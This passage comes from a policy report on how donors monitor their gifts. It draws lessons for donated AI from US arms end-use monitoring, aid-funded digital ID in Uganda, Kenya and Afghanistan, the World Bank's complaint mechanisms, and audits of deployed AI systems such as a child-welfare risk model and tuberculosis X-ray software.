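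The State Department also donates police and border equipment. It monitors items worth more than $10,000, along with arms and goods that have both civilian and military uses, according to the State Department Office of Inspector General. In Ukraine, the number of donated items it had to monitor grew from 12,000 in January 2022 to more than 146,000 in July 2024. A price threshold is a sensible way to choose which trucks to track, but it would work badly for AI. At 4 US cents a patient, a clinic that saw 20 people a day would use less than $300 worth of AI Consult in a year, yet the tool would handle thousands of medical notes.

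### When inspectors cannot reach the weapons

Enhanced monitoring is much stricter, but it depends on access. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring in Israel* (2025) examined how the Pentagon tracked sensitive equipment there. The Dayton Daily News reported that in November 2024, checks were up to date for 44% of the items available for inspection, down from 69% before the war that began in October 2023. Checks on the other 56% were more than 30 days late.

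The embassy office blamed the war and a shortage of staff. According to The Jerusalem Post, US State Department travel restrictions also kept inspectors away, so the donor's own rules were sometimes the obstacle. Neither of the two American bodies that oversee the office had inspected it during the war, though an inspection might have revealed the problem sooner.

The auditors cautioned that incomplete monitoring does not imply that Israel misused the weapons. Even a complete inventory would not have shown whether it did. Noury (2025) reports in *Over $13 billion in US military aid to Israel improperly tracked* that the main danger the auditors identified was that adversaries could obtain the equipment and study American technology. The enhanced checks are designed to prevent such losses and do not examine whether a particular air strike was lawful.

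US monitoring of the weapons it gave Ukraine improved during the war. The US embassy in Kyiv closed when Russia invaded in February 2022, and American staff could not resume even limited inventories in the country until October. By February 2023, checks on 87% of the sensitive items were overdue, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon watchdog raps delinquent tracking of over $1B in high-tech weapons* (2024). The figure fell to 60% that June and to 12% in May 2024, even though the value of the equipment grew from $1.69 billion to $2.61 billion over the last year of that period.

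The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation of Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Provided to Ukraine* (2024) credits better procedures at the embassy and reporting by the Ukrainians. The Pentagon had changed its rules to let recipients in war zones count their own equipment, and had approved barcode scanners for the job. The Intercept (2025) also credits an increase in American staff.

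Ukraine shows that a donor can improve monitoring that started poorly, and that the recipient can do much of the monitoring itself. But Ukraine had a strong reason to cooperate because it badly wanted more weapons, and it was reporting where the weapons were, not whether its soldiers had misused them. A health ministry could similarly send a donor reliable counts of the clinics using an AI tool and still conceal its own misuse of the tool.

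In Ukraine, records were weakest for American weapons that other countries had passed on. The Pentagon's database had no inventory data for 30% of these sensitive items, because the Pentagon and the State Department had not agreed on how to notify the embassy offices in the giving and receiving countries. A donor could lose track of an AI tool in the same way if a nonprofit installed it for one ministry and that ministry lent it to another.

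### The procedure for civilian harm

In 2023 the State Department set up a separate procedure for handling reports that foreign forces might have harmed civilians with American arms. The department was supposed to establish whether such arms were involved, assess whether there had been a violation, and decide how to respond.

The department received 617 reports between August 2023 and December 2024, according to GAO's *Human Rights* (2025). By then it had not finished investigating any of the reports it considered credible. Officials said they needed more resources. The procedure also accepted reports only from within the US government, although the United Nations and others had identified thousands of incidents in the Israel-Hamas war alone. GAO recommended accepting outside reports, but the department said this would be impractical.

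In December 2025 the department told GAO that it no longer used the procedure, which was meant to turn each report into a finding. It said it had stopped because no statute required the procedure and the procedure would not have enough resources to work. The next month it said that it still tracks civilian harm to inform its reviews of arms transfers.

The inventories have lasted longer than the investigations, partly because a statute requires the monitoring and Congress expects an annual account of it. They are also easier, since an inspector can count missiles in a day, while working out who dropped a particular bomb, and why, may take months. An AI donor that promised to investigate harm would probably also be tempted to keep the simple checks and drop the difficult ones. A contract could make the investigations harder to drop by requiring them and setting aside money for them.

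### The case for the system

Counting the violations that inspectors find understates what monitoring achieves, because it leaves out any violations that monitoring deters. An officer who knows that an American will count the missiles every year has a good reason not to sell one. This deterrent is probably real for missiles and night-vision devices, but it is much weaker for unauthorized uses, which inspectors are unlikely to detect, and for equipment that an embassy might see once in several years.

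A recipient's advance consent to inspection also lets an official ask to see a storeroom without making an accusation. Sale and lease agreements must reserve the right to verify credible reports of misuse, and DSCA can order a special assessment of particular weapons if intelligence or another source suggests a violation. Consent does not guarantee access, but a refusal is informative, and under Blue Lantern a company that refuses can be denied its next licence.

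The United States can also threaten to stop supplying arms. If the president or Congress finds that a country has substantially violated its agreement, the law generally bars further sales and deliveries until the violation ends and the country promises not to repeat it. The government can also cancel or suspend a sales contract in "unusual or compelling circumstances" if the national interest requires it. In one case GAO reviewed, the State Department confirmed an unauthorized transfer, paused security assistance to the country and redirected millions of dollars meant for it.

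Such consequences appear to be uncommon. GAO selected 12 incidents in 12 countries for closer study, and American officials approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to those countries while the incidents were under investigation. A recipient that keeps receiving approvals while a case stays open for years has little reason to fear the outcome, although some of the allegations may have been minor or mistaken, and stopping every sale over an unproven report would be unreasonable. The president can also let some sales and deliveries continue despite a violation if stopping them would significantly harm American security, but Congress can overrule this.

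Judging by the record of arms transfers, a donor can keep track of valuable objects if it pays enough inspectors and the recipient cooperates. The evidence that it can detect misuse is poor, partly because of how inspections have been designed and funded. The United States has never made misuse the main target of its inspections, so the record does not prove that a better-funded attempt would fail.

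### What carries over to AI

Some features of arms monitoring would work for AI, depending on what the donor gives. The table compares three forms of gift.

| Feature of arms monitoring | Hosted AI | Open weights | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent to inspection before delivery | The agreement can say who may read the logs and visit the offices that use the system | The agreement can cover the machines a donor pays for, but not other copies | The agreement can give inspectors access to the data centre |
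| Annual count by serial number | A list of accounts shows who is supposed to have access | Of no use, because copying a model leaves the original in place | Can reveal theft, resale or an unauthorized move |
| Special check after a credible report | Investigators can compare the logs with what users and patients say | Investigators need the local machines, and the operator may have deleted the records | Investigators can visit the site and ask for records of who used the chips |
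| Stopping later supply | The supplier can cut off access at once | The donor can withhold money, training and technical help, but existing copies keep working | The donor can withhold new chips and parts, but existing chips keep working |

Monitors of hosted AI have one advantage over arms inspectors, because the supplier's logs can show them remotely how a ministry used the model, even during a war. A donor therefore has the best chance of detecting a purpose violation when the gift is hosted access, although the logs don't show what happens after the model is used.

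A donor government or foundation would not automatically see those logs. If the supplier noticed possible misuse, it might decide for itself what to report, as American embassies did. The agreement should therefore define which incidents must be reported, name the person who receives the report and set a deadline for a decision. It should also protect patients' privacy, which is a much smaller concern in weapons inspections.

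The forbidden uses need to be just as clear. GAO describes an aircraft that a recipient may have used for an unauthorized purpose. The State Department decided this was not a violation because the transfer agreement had not clearly limited how the recipient could use the aircraft. A memorandum that promised only "responsible use" of a clinic tool would have the same problem. A clause that barred the ministry from using patients' notes for policing or immigration enforcement would give a monitor something definite to check.

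Chips most resemble the equipment that Golden Sentry already inspects. They are physical, valuable and easy to resell, so an annual count by serial number could work well. The US Commerce Department already controls exports of many goods with both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *FY 2025 Annual Report* says these controls have kept sensitive goods and emerging technologies from "parties of concern". But diversion is only part of the problem, because even a perfect inventory would not show how anyone was using the chips.

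A donor has the least to inspect when the model's weights are open, although it can still investigate if a journalist or former employee reports misuse. The threat to stop later supply is also weak, because the recipient can download the next version of the model without the donor's help.

A donor that can cut off access may still be right to hesitate, because patients who had no part in the misuse could suffer. It could instead keep the clinics running, close the accounts that officials had misused and hold back the next gift until the ministry allowed an investigation. The agreement would have to permit each of these, because a donor whose only sanction is to end the whole programme may never use it.

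## Whether people harmed can obtain a remedy: the record of aid-funded digital ID

Cutting off a government that misuses a donated system may protect future victims, but people already harmed still need a remedy, such as correction or compensation. Digital identity systems show how hard a remedy can be to get. Foreign donors have helped pay for these systems, or for programmes that rely on them, and governments have then made the ID compulsory for services such as health care and pensions.

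### From enrolment to the clinic door

At enrolment, an official records a person's name, date of birth and other details, takes a photograph and scans the person's fingerprints or irises. Software compares these biometrics with every record in the database to stop anyone from registering twice. The ID authority then issues a number and usually a card. When the person later asks for a service, a clinic may just look at the card, while a pension office may scan a finger and compare it with the print stored under that number.

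The two comparisons carry different risks. Suppose the software wrongly matches two strangers' fingerprints once in a million comparisons. This would rarely matter when a pension office checks a woman against her own record, but checking a new applicant against 15 million records would produce about 15 false matches. Designers therefore combine prints from several fingers, make the test stricter and have staff review doubtful cases. At the pension office, a stricter test also rejects more people whose fingerprints have worn away. If the scanner wrongly rejected 2% of 100,000 pensioners on payday, 2,000 people would go home without money unless staff could identify them in another way.

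People can also lose services without any biometric error, because they live too far from an enrolment office, they have no birth certificate, or a clerk typed the wrong year. The data can be misused as well. A single ID number lets officials link records that used to be separate, and whoever controls the database later can search it for purposes that nobody mentioned at enrolment.

### Uganda's old people and pregnant women

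Uganda launched its national ID, known as Ndaga Muntu, in 2014. *Chased Away and Left to Die* (Cioffi, Kiira and colleagues, 2021), a report by two Ugandan organizations and New York University's Center for Human Rights and Global Justice (CHRGJ), says the general who ran the project described it as part of the country's "arsenal of security weapons". A 2015 law required institutions that provide public services to ask for the card or number (OpenGlobalRights, *Human rights gateway or gatekeeper*). Public health centres began to demand the ID in 2019, and in 2021 the government announced that people would need it for Covid-19 vaccines.

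The Ugandan state paid most of the ID system's cost, which Cioffi and colleagues put at $206 million or more over ten years. The World Bank helped to build the system by giving the ID authority at least $10 million through a project on maternal and child health. Britain and Ireland helped to fund the Senior Citizens' Grant, a cash payment for people over 80 that came to depend on the system, because people needed a correct ID to claim it.

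Each could notice different problems. The World Bank could ask the authority how many people it had failed to register. Britain and Ireland had not paid for the ID, but they could see whether old people were getting their money and could press the government to accept another proof of age. A donor whose health programme relies on somebody else's AI tool would be in the same position as Britain and Ireland.

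The researchers calculated that between 23% and 33% of Ugandan adults had no card. The range is wide because the official figures conflict. The authority reported issuing 14.6 million cards by October 2018, but the auditor general counted 12.7 million in 2019. In March 2020 the government said it had printed 18.3 million cards and issued 15.2 million, so about 3 million had not reached their owners. Replacing a card or correcting an error cost at least 50,000 shillings ($14), roughly 20 days' income for someone living on the international poverty line.

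In February 2021, the researchers were at a health centre in Kayunga when staff told a bleeding pregnant woman that they would not treat her without her ID card. Okye, a blind man of 88 who had never had a birth certificate, could not claim the grant because his ID gave his age as 79. Others had correct cards but worn fingerprints, or were too frail to travel to have them scanned. People in Nebbi said that a sick man died on the way and that officials then took his fingerprints to release the final payment.

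The researchers did not choose their 459 interviewees at random, so the interviews cannot show how often clinics turned patients away. The scale is clearer for the grant. Senior sources told Cioffi and colleagues that preliminary figures from an official count showed at least 50,000 older people with no ID or an incorrect one. Uganda had about 197,700 people over 80.

Two private philanthropies, Omidyar Network and the Open Society Foundations, paid for this investigation, and none of the system's funders did. The World Bank had studied the system in 2018 and praised its "unrivalled and successful launch", though the study's lead author later told the researchers that the published version differed from his own on crucial points. In their reviews, funders may be better at recording how quickly a government issues cards than at finding the people who never received one.

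Staff at Bukana health centre refused to treat a sick child because the mother had no card. When the child went into convulsions, angry neighbours gathered, and the staff gave in. They then stopped requiring the card for anyone. This was the quickest remedy the researchers describe. Staff could drop the requirement because they were still able to treat patients without the card, but a pension official cannot do the same when the payment system requires a fingerprint to release money.

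The formal route was much slower. Campaigners first met the ID authority, government ministries and a World Bank team. Unwanted Witness' *Making More Out of Government's Digital Identity Initiatives* describes the results as "disappointing". In April 2022 three organizations asked the High Court to make the government accept other forms of identification, according to a statement from Unwanted Witness (2022), one of the three. Biometric Update's *Ugandan digital ID on trial* reports that the government defended the system as "all inclusive".

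The court ruled in 2025. According to an opinion article in The Observer, a Ugandan newspaper, Justice Boniface Wamala found that government agencies had excluded eligible people through "misfeasance", meaning that they had carried out lawful duties wrongly. Although the claimants had proved much of their case, he did not order any reforms, and a man in Okye's position was no closer to being paid. The article suggests registering old people at home, as India did after its biometric system shut out thousands of them.

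### Kenya's missing assessment

Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 requires an organization to assess the risks to people before it handles their data in ways likely to endanger their rights. The government began to issue Huduma cards without writing this assessment. The Katiba Institute, which campaigns on constitutional law, and the legal scholar Yash Pal Ghai sued the government over this.

On October 14, 2021, in *Republic v Joe Mucheru*, Justice Ngaah of the High Court of Kenya quashed the decision to roll out the card and ordered the government to carry out the assessment before processing data or issuing cards. The court applied the Act even though the government had collected much of the data before the Act existed. Privacy International's *Data Protection Impact Assessments and ID systems* treats this point as important for other ID systems.

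The claimants in Kenya had an easier task than those in Uganda because they needed to show only that the data protection impact assessment was missing, not that the card had deprived anyone of a pension or a hospital bed. By the time of the ruling, the government had already spent about 10 billion shillings ($90 million) and issued more than 10 million cards, according to Biometric Update's *Kenya's digital ID ruled illegal until data protection impact assessment completed*. The extract published by the Citizenship Rights in Africa Initiative shows that Justice Ngaah declined to prohibit the rollout, partly because he could not tell whether it had already finished. His orders corrected the procedure but gave individual cardholders no remedy.

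After losing in court, the government again failed to carry out an assessment, this time for the card's successor, Maisha Namba. The High Court halted that scheme as a result, according to the University of Copenhagen's *History repeats with Kenyan High Court blocking Maisha Namba*.

The World Bank supported an earlier population register in Kenya, which the government later used as the basis for the Huduma scheme, and civil registration systems that ran alongside the scheme. *Digital identity* (2022), an article by the digital rights organization Access Now, originally reported that the Bank had supported Huduma directly, but later corrected this. It is hard to hold a donor responsible for everything a government later builds on a database the donor supported. But a donor can foresee that a national register will have further uses, and it could require a new assessment each time the government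 adds one.

The same law could help Kenyan patients whose records go into a donated AI tool. If the tool creates a high risk to their rights, the operator must assess that risk before using the tool, whoever paid for the tool. A patients' group could ask for the assessment before any clinic starts using the tool, while it is still easy to change.

### Afghanistan's change of government

The governments that had accepted outside help in Uganda and Kenya were still in power when people complained, but in Afghanistan a hostile movement, the Taliban, took over the state. During the war, the United States had paid for biometric systems to identify insurgents, screen recruits and keep nonexistent soldiers off the army's payroll, while other donors supported civilian systems. When the Taliban captured Kabul in August 2021, they gained control of government offices and the databases in them. The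 Intercept reported that month that they had also seized American hand-held scanners.

Human Rights Watch warned in March 2022 that these biometric systems could help the Taliban find people who had worked for the previous government or for foreign forces. It is difficult to establish how often they did, because a stolen scanner has limited use without access to the central database, and the Taliban could also find people through neighbours, paper files and informers. But a former soldier could not change his fingerprints, and he could not safely ask the Taliban to delete the records of them.

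Access Now first wrote that the World Bank had promoted Afghanistan's biometric ID. It later corrected this, saying that, according to available sources, the Bank's recent funding had gone towards enrolling people in the older, paper-based ID.

As Afghanistan shows, giving a health ministry its own copy of an AI tool's logs is risky, because the next government would inherit a record of who sought treatment and for what. A donor could reduce the risk by leaving names out of the logs, storing elsewhere the key that links entries to patients, and deleting old entries on a fixed schedule. It would have to do this from the start, because it cannot get the records back once the government has fallen.

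### The argument over the World Bank's role

CHRGJ's *Paving a Digital Road to Hell?* (2022) accuses the World Bank and its Identification for Development programme, ID4D, of playing a central part in spreading one model of digital ID. The model, which draws heavily on India's biometric system, Aadhaar, gives people what the report calls a "transactional" identity. This lets a bank or clinic confirm who they are but does not settle their legal status or rights. A member of a stateless minority might prove her name at a bank and still have no right to live in the country.

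CHRGJ argues that such systems have contributed to severe and widespread human rights violations, while nobody has convincingly proved the promised benefits. It wants governments and donors to slow down. In 2022 more than 70 organizations and individuals asked the World Bank for an independent assessment of its role. They wanted it to cover the projects' effects on people's rights as well as their results, according to Privacy International's *Letter from global CSOs to the World Bank*.

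The World Bank's case for digital ID begins with the harm of having no ID. More than a billion people could not prove their legal identity, and in the Bank's 2017 data Uganda ranked 16th of 187 countries by the share of people without ID. The Bank's *Inclusive and Trusted Digital ID Can Unlock Opportunities* (2019) argues that people increasingly need a reliable way to prove who they are as economies grow more complex and public programmes go digital. The Bank's ID4D programme adds that digital ID helps governments prevent fraud and pay the right people.

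The Bank also cites as safeguards ten principles on identification that it helped to draw up, first published in 2017. They call for universal access without discrimination and for independent oversight of complaints. By these standards, Uganda's clinics departed from the Bank's model when they turned women away. But the principles are voluntary, and the women could not use them to make a clinic treat them.

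Loan conditions carry more force. In 2022 the Bank delayed money for Nigeria's digital ID programme until the country had data protection rules. Access Now welcomed this but said it was not enough to protect the most vulnerable. Its objection is sound, because a data protection rule would not have helped Okye. He needed a condition that pay offices accept other evidence of age, such as the word of local leaders. Uganda had let old people prove their age in several ways when it piloted the grant, so such a condition would have kept an existing practice.

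The reported benefits go mostly to institutions. According to a paper quoted in Biometric Update's *New digital public infrastructure program from World Bank aims for inclusivity*, Aadhaar cut the cost of checking an identity from $10–20 to $0.27. In Uganda, a USAID-funded study estimated that the government would gain $42.6 million a year from a system that had cost $56.2 million. Most of the estimated savings came from avoiding duplicate voter registration and removing fictitious workers from the public payroll.

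That study counted only costs and benefits to the government. If an eligible woman gave up on her pension because her card was wrong, her loss would not appear among the costs, and the unpaid pension might look like a saving. An AI tool that screens benefit claims could look successful for the same reason, unless somebody checked what happened to the people it refused.

Cioffi and colleagues write that digital ID is not inherently bad and that the exclusion in Uganda was not inevitable. Both sides accept that people need to prove who they are and want systems that include everyone. They differ over whether a funder should support a system before it knows that people without a card can still get care. The Ugandan government imposed the card requirement, so it bears the main responsibility for the result. But the Bank financed the authority and praised the launch, and it could have first asked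 whether people without a card would still get care.

### Taking a complaint to the Bank

Lawsuits against development banks rarely succeed because the banks have legal immunity. People harmed by a World Bank project can instead complain to its Inspection Panel, which the Bank's board created in 1993 after protests over projects such as the Narmada dams in India. The Panel, the first body of its kind at a development bank, has three members and reports to the board rather than to the Bank's management.

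Any two people in the country can file a complaint with the World Bank's Inspection Panel if they believe the project has harmed them or probably will. A local representative can file for them, and a foreign one can in exceptional cases. They don't need a lawyer, a special form or knowledge of the Bank's policies, and they can ask the Panel to keep their names secret. They must first raise the problem with the Bank's management. The Panel's *How to File a Complaint (Request for Inspection)* and *Operating Procedures* (2025) set out what happens next.

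| Stage | Time | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| The Panel checks the complaint | 15 business days | It registers the complaint, asks for more information or closes the case |
| Management replies | 21 business days | It defends the Bank's conduct, admits a failure or proposes a correction |
| The Panel makes a recommendation | 21 business days | The board decides whether to allow an investigation |
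| The complainants and the government try mediation, if both agree | Up to a year, plus six months if both want it | An agreement closes the case |
| The Panel investigates, if mediation fails or does not happen | Usually about six months | It reports whether a serious failure by the Bank caused harm |
| Management proposes an action plan | Six weeks | The board decides whether to approve it, and management reports on progress every year |

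If mediation ran to its time limit and failed, the complainants would wait more than two years for a plan. The Panel investigates only the Bank, not the borrowing government, and cannot order anyone to pay compensation. In a case like Uganda's, it could find that Bank staff had overlooked the risk to people without cards, but it could not tell a clinic to treat them. Mediation might achieve more for individuals if the government agrees to take part.

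If the board approved the project on or after September 8, 2020, people can complain until 15 months after the loan's closing date. For projects approved earlier, they must complain before the loan closes and before the Bank has paid out 95% of it.

Either deadline could bar many claims about digital ID. If a clerk records the wrong date of birth, the mistake might do no harm until the person reaches pension age, decades after the loan closed. With AI, a later update could cause the harm. If a supplier replaced the model in a Bank-financed clinic tool two years after the loan closed, and the new model led staff to send sick children home, the children's parents would be too late to complain.

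The Panel also refuses complaints about procurement. Parents could complain that the Bank failed to make sure anyone assessed the tool's risks to patients, but probably not that the ministry bought it from the wrong company.

The Inspection Panel had received only 186 complaints by May 2026, fewer than six a year, and 52 of them came from Africa, according to Global Issues' *The World Bank Wants to Change the Way It Manages Complaints* (2026). Typical subjects are resettlement, public consultation and environmental damage. The cases in the Panel's announcements from March to August 2026 include a highway in India, a river basin in Tanzania and cyclone recovery in Mozambique, but none concerns digital ID. Villagers who lose their land to a dam know what has happened and can organize, but a pensioner whose date of birth is recorded wrongly may think she is the only one affected and may never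 learn that the Bank helped pay for the system.

A recent complaint about Ecuador's census alleged a similar harm. Bank Information Center's *Statement on the Inspection Panel's Recommendation* says that the census was badly carried out and undercounted households headed by women, and that marginalized communities faced budget cuts because officials use its figures to allocate money for services. In January 2025 the Panel recommended against an investigation. This doesn't rule out complaints about faulty data, since the Panel decides each case on its facts, but it is not encouraging for people whom a digital system has missed.

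Uganda's campaigners might have been able to use the Panel, since the Bank had funded the ID authority and they had already raised their concerns with Bank staff. They chose the courts, partly to set a precedent and draw public attention. A court can also give orders to the government, which the Panel cannot do, although the judge in this case gave none.

### When the board disagrees with its watchdog

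The IFC, which finances private companies, has its own watchdog, the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman. *International Finance Corporation watchdog in turmoil following scathing report on microfinance* (Dooley, 2026) reports that the office found that an IFC deal involving microfinance in Cambodia had violated the institution's safeguard policies. The IFC's board rejected the findings, and the head of the office resigned. Although a board may have good reasons to disagree with an investigator, the complainants then have nobody higher to turn to inside the institution, and the board that overruled the watchdog also oversees the lending.

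In June 2026 the Bank's boards decided to merge the Panel, its mediation service and the IFC's watchdog into one body. The World Bank (2026) says the merger will make complaining simpler, the new body will report directly to the boards, and protections will not weaken. The existing offices and rules remain in place until the new body is ready.

A single office would help people who cannot tell which part of the Bank paid for a project. An AI programme could combine a public loan to a ministry with an IFC investment in the company that built the tool, and a patient should not have to work out which one caused the harm. Critics worry that the office will not be independent. In Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank accountability mechanisms merger* (2026), the law professor Danny Bradlow says that the investigators will be independent only if the board appoints them and management has no say in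 their work. More than 50 organizations asked the board to include civil society in choosing the new head. The Bank began to advertise the job in August.

Bank Information Center's *The World Bank Group has a rare chance* describes a deeper problem, the Bank's "persistent inability to deliver remedy" after its projects cause harm. A merger does not provide money for compensation, but the Bank could do so by requiring each project to set some aside.

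The boards approved the merger before anyone had written the new body's detailed rules, so the deadline could still change. For software, the period for complaints could run from the day a public service stops using the system instead of the day the loan closes. The Bank would object, with some reason, that it has little influence over a project it no longer finances. One compromise would keep the present deadline for findings against the Bank but require the borrower to run a local complaints office as long as the system is in use.

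Even if much improved, the World Bank's Inspection Panel would cover only projects the Bank finances, so it could not hear a complaint about a foundation's grant or a company's free credits. A recipient that wants its citizens to have a remedy for harm from those gifts has to write one into the agreement. Whoever hears the complaints should have the power to correct a record or order a new decision by a person. Staff should also be free to serve someone while the complaint is open, so that a patient the system fails to recognize can be treated without waiting for the investigation.

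## Whether failures in deployed AI can be found, and at what cost

People can seek a remedy only after somebody notices that a system has failed them, and few outsiders have checked for failures in poorer countries. Galdon Clavell and Magaard count fewer than twenty published audits and assessments of AI systems over the past ten years in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia combined. A 2024 inventory lists 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone.

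### How reliable the count is

These two numbers can't be used to calculate what share of systems has been audited. The researchers who compiled the inventory often could not find out who ran an algorithm or whether it was still in use. The evaluations cover a much larger area than the inventory, and three of them tested commercial face or speech recognition services in India, not government systems.

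Galdon Clavell and Magaard name the evaluations they found but do not describe how they searched, so another researcher could not repeat the count. The total also depends on what is included. They describe eight audits in the strict sense, two of them unpublished. GobLab, a Chilean university laboratory, has assessed more than a dozen public-sector models, and Eticas has carried out 13 lighter assessments in Africa and Asia. Counting every audit and assessment separately would give a total above thirty, so the published figure appears to count each collection of assessments as one.

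Eticas' commercial interest matters here too, and Galdon Clavell is president of an international association of algorithmic auditors. The count also leaves out any reviews that ministries and companies kept private. But even forty evaluations would be very few for regions where most of the world's people live. Outsiders may be unable to do more. Amnesty International tried to audit a welfare system in the Indian state of Telangana but could not get access to it.

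### The child-welfare model

The most detailed case is the unreleased audit of a Latin American government's system for predicting risks to children. The model used 280 variables from seven sets of official records and covered 3.9 million children. Each month it produced lists for local childhood offices in pilot areas, with an alert for any child whose score was in the top 5%.

The headline measure of its performance was an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.94. This means that, given a random pair of children, one whom the authorities had separated from the family and one whom they had not, the model would give the separated child the higher score 94% of the time. That figure is not the share of alerts that were right, or the share of separated children the model found. At the threshold the system used for alerts, the model found 73% of the separated children.

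Separations were rare, at about 3 in every 1,000 children. The table applies this rate to a million children, assuming the alerts cover exactly the top 5%.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated from the family | 2,190 | 810 | 3,000 |
| Not separated | 47,810 | 949,190 | 997,000 |
| Total | 50,000 | 950,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only about 4% of the alerts (2,190 of 50,000) concern a child in the group the model was meant to identify. That is still about 15 times the rate among all children, so the alerts could help an office decide whom to visit first. The greater danger is to the 810 children in that group who get no alert, because a caseworker who believes the model is 94% accurate may stop worrying about them.

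Strictly speaking, the rarity of separations does not affect the AUC, which always compares one child who was separated with one who was not, although Galdon Clavell and Magaard write that it inflated the figure. Rarity lowers the share of alerts that are right. If separations were ten times as common and the model told the two groups apart equally well, about a third of its alerts would be right instead of 4%, but the AUC would still be 0.94, so anyone who monitored only the AUC would miss the difference.

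The auditors could calculate the detection rate from government data, without visiting families. Another fault, in the choice of what to predict, was harder to measure. The developers had tested five possible outcomes and chose separation because the model predicted it best, not because it most closely matched a violation of a child's rights. Many children suffer serious abuse or neglect without ever entering a separation programme, in some cases because the agency never hears of them, and even a detection rate of 100% would not reveal them.

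The model also scored 16- and 17-year-olds and children with no information about their parents, although the developers had left both groups out of its training and testing. Citizens were 1.62 times as likely as foreign children to get a high score, perhaps because many migrant children had no national identification number and so were missing from the records. Children with a relative who had been through the protection agency were almost nine times as likely as other children to get a high score. An auditor can use such differences to decide what to investigate, but they do not prove that the scores were wrong, because the real risks may differ too.

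The auditors recommended telling caseworkers the detection rate and recording migrant and indigenous status only to check the model. The institutions that commissioned the report never released it, so Galdon Clavell and Magaard cannot say whether the government changed anything, though they assume the system is still running.

### Hospital warnings and other audits

Robot Laura, a Brazilian program, warns hospital staff when a patient may be getting worse. It bases each warning on the patient's last five sets of vital signs. By 2021 it had processed more than 8.6 million patient visits at 40 hospitals and clinics. The Inter-American Development Bank commissioned Eticas to audit it and published the results. The developer supplied 2,874 patient records from one hospital for the audit.

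The developers trained the program to predict deaths in hospital and deliberately made it cautious. It predicted death for 31.2% of men, of whom 17.4% died, and for 26.2% of women, of whom 12.3% died. It missed few cases but gave staff many false alarms. Among patients aged 18 to 39, however, 67.9% of the warnings about men were correct, compared with 39.3% of those about women. The program also missed younger women who were in danger at 1.43 times the rate in the comparison group.

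A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms about younger women, but it would also miss more of those in danger. The auditors therefore recommended recalibrating the program, testing it again by age and sex, and warning staff in the meantime that it underestimated the danger to younger women. The exact percentages are uncertain, because the records probably included few deaths among patients under 40, and one hospital may not be typical of the other sites.

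The clearest discovery of misuse came from a lawsuit. In 2022, technical examinations ordered by an Argentine court found that Buenos Aires' facial recognition system had run searches on more than 15,000 people who were not on the list of fugitives, although the law restricted it to that list. The system was then declared unconstitutional.

Outsiders can sometimes find faults without a court order or the owner's help. Researchers at the University of Buenos Aires reconstructed a model for predicting teenage pregnancy in Salta, Argentina, from its published method, and found that its training data was contaminated. But outsiders can do this only if the developer has published enough detail.

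Eticas carried out its 13 lighter assessments with Germany's GIZ between 2022 and 2026. In every system, it found risks that the developers could fix. For a Ugandan program that estimates coffee yields from photographs, the assessors recommended balancing the numbers of men and women in the training data and removing farmers' identities before releasing any of the data. For a Rwandan landslide warning system, they recommended adding data on population and construction so that its risk maps would stay current as people moved and built.

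One assessment covered a chatbot that advises farmers in Kenya and India. The chatbot's developers had checked its answers against a set of test questions and had people review sensitive topics, but they had no structured defence against prompt injection, in which someone slips instructions into the text a model reads, and no plan for handling AI incidents. Several organizations supplied the data, the model and the service, and the assessors asked who would be responsible for accuracy, updates and harm once the advice reached a farmer.

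Most of the 13 systems were at an early stage, when changes are cheap. The assessments are therefore better evidence that reviewers can spot problems before deployment than that they can find failures in a system already in use. Galdon Clavell and Magaard also give no evidence that farmers or villagers were better off after the assessments.

### Noticing drift in tuberculosis software

An audit describes a system at one moment, so it can't reveal that the system got worse a year later. Programs that look for tuberculosis in chest X-rays show how much work it takes to notice such a decline. Brown and Yamoah cite an early Tanzanian evaluation in which one such program, CAD4TB, had an AUC of 0.84. As with the child-welfare model, this figure does not show how many patients the program would miss in practice, because that depends on the threshold each health service has to set for its own patients.

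A new version of the software may score the same image differently. Suppose a service chose a threshold of 50 because it caught 90% of people with tuberculosis, and after an update the same threshold catches only 80%. The software would still appear to work, and the clinics might send fewer people for tests.

To notice the fall, somebody has to find out who really has tuberculosis, including among the people the software cleared. A standard formula gives the number of confirmed cases needed:

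n = [(1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.84 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) ÷ (0.9 − 0.8)]² ≈ 86

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. Among 86 people with tuberculosis, the software would catch about 77 at the old rate and about 69 at the new one, so the check has to detect a difference of eight or nine patients.

If 1% of the people screened have tuberculosis, finding 86 cases means confirming whether each of 8,600 people has the disease. A site that screened 100 people a day would need 86 days. At an assumed $10 per laboratory test, the tests alone would cost $86,000.

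Even this estimate is optimistic, because it treats the old rate of 90% as exactly known. If that figure also came from a sample, the service would need about 199 cases before the update and another 199 after it, or nearly 20,000 people each time. Detecting a smaller fall, from 90% to 85%, would take about 316 cases even if the old rate were exactly known.

It is much cheaper to run stored X-rays from patients with confirmed tuberculosis through both the old and new versions before an update. The X-rays have to include some from patients whom the old version missed, perhaps found through a survey or because they had symptoms. If every X-ray came from a patient whom the old version had flagged, that version would appear to catch 100% of cases.

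To look for changes in the patients or the X-ray machines, which stored images cannot reveal, a service could track the share of people the software flags. This costs almost nothing. If the share changed suddenly, the service could order laboratory tests for a sample of people who had scored just below the threshold, where missed cases are most likely. This would measure the detection rate less precisely than testing everyone, but it could give an early warning at a price a district could afford.

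### Language models in clinics

A language model is harder to check than an X-ray program because it gives written advice about almost any illness, and no single laboratory test can show whether the advice was right. Researchers have mostly asked physicians to judge the advice, and the results depend heavily on which physicians they ask and what information those physicians have.

Penda audited 100 cases itself and found no unsafe answers. A panel of physicians later reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024, when clinicians were still using the first version of AI Consult. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that the panel found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of these records (7.8%). If the true rate was 7.8%, the chance of finding no harmful answers in a random sample of 100 would be about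 three in 10,000. The two groups of reviewers therefore probably applied different standards or looked at different kinds of answer. The panel assessed only the tool's longest form of advice.

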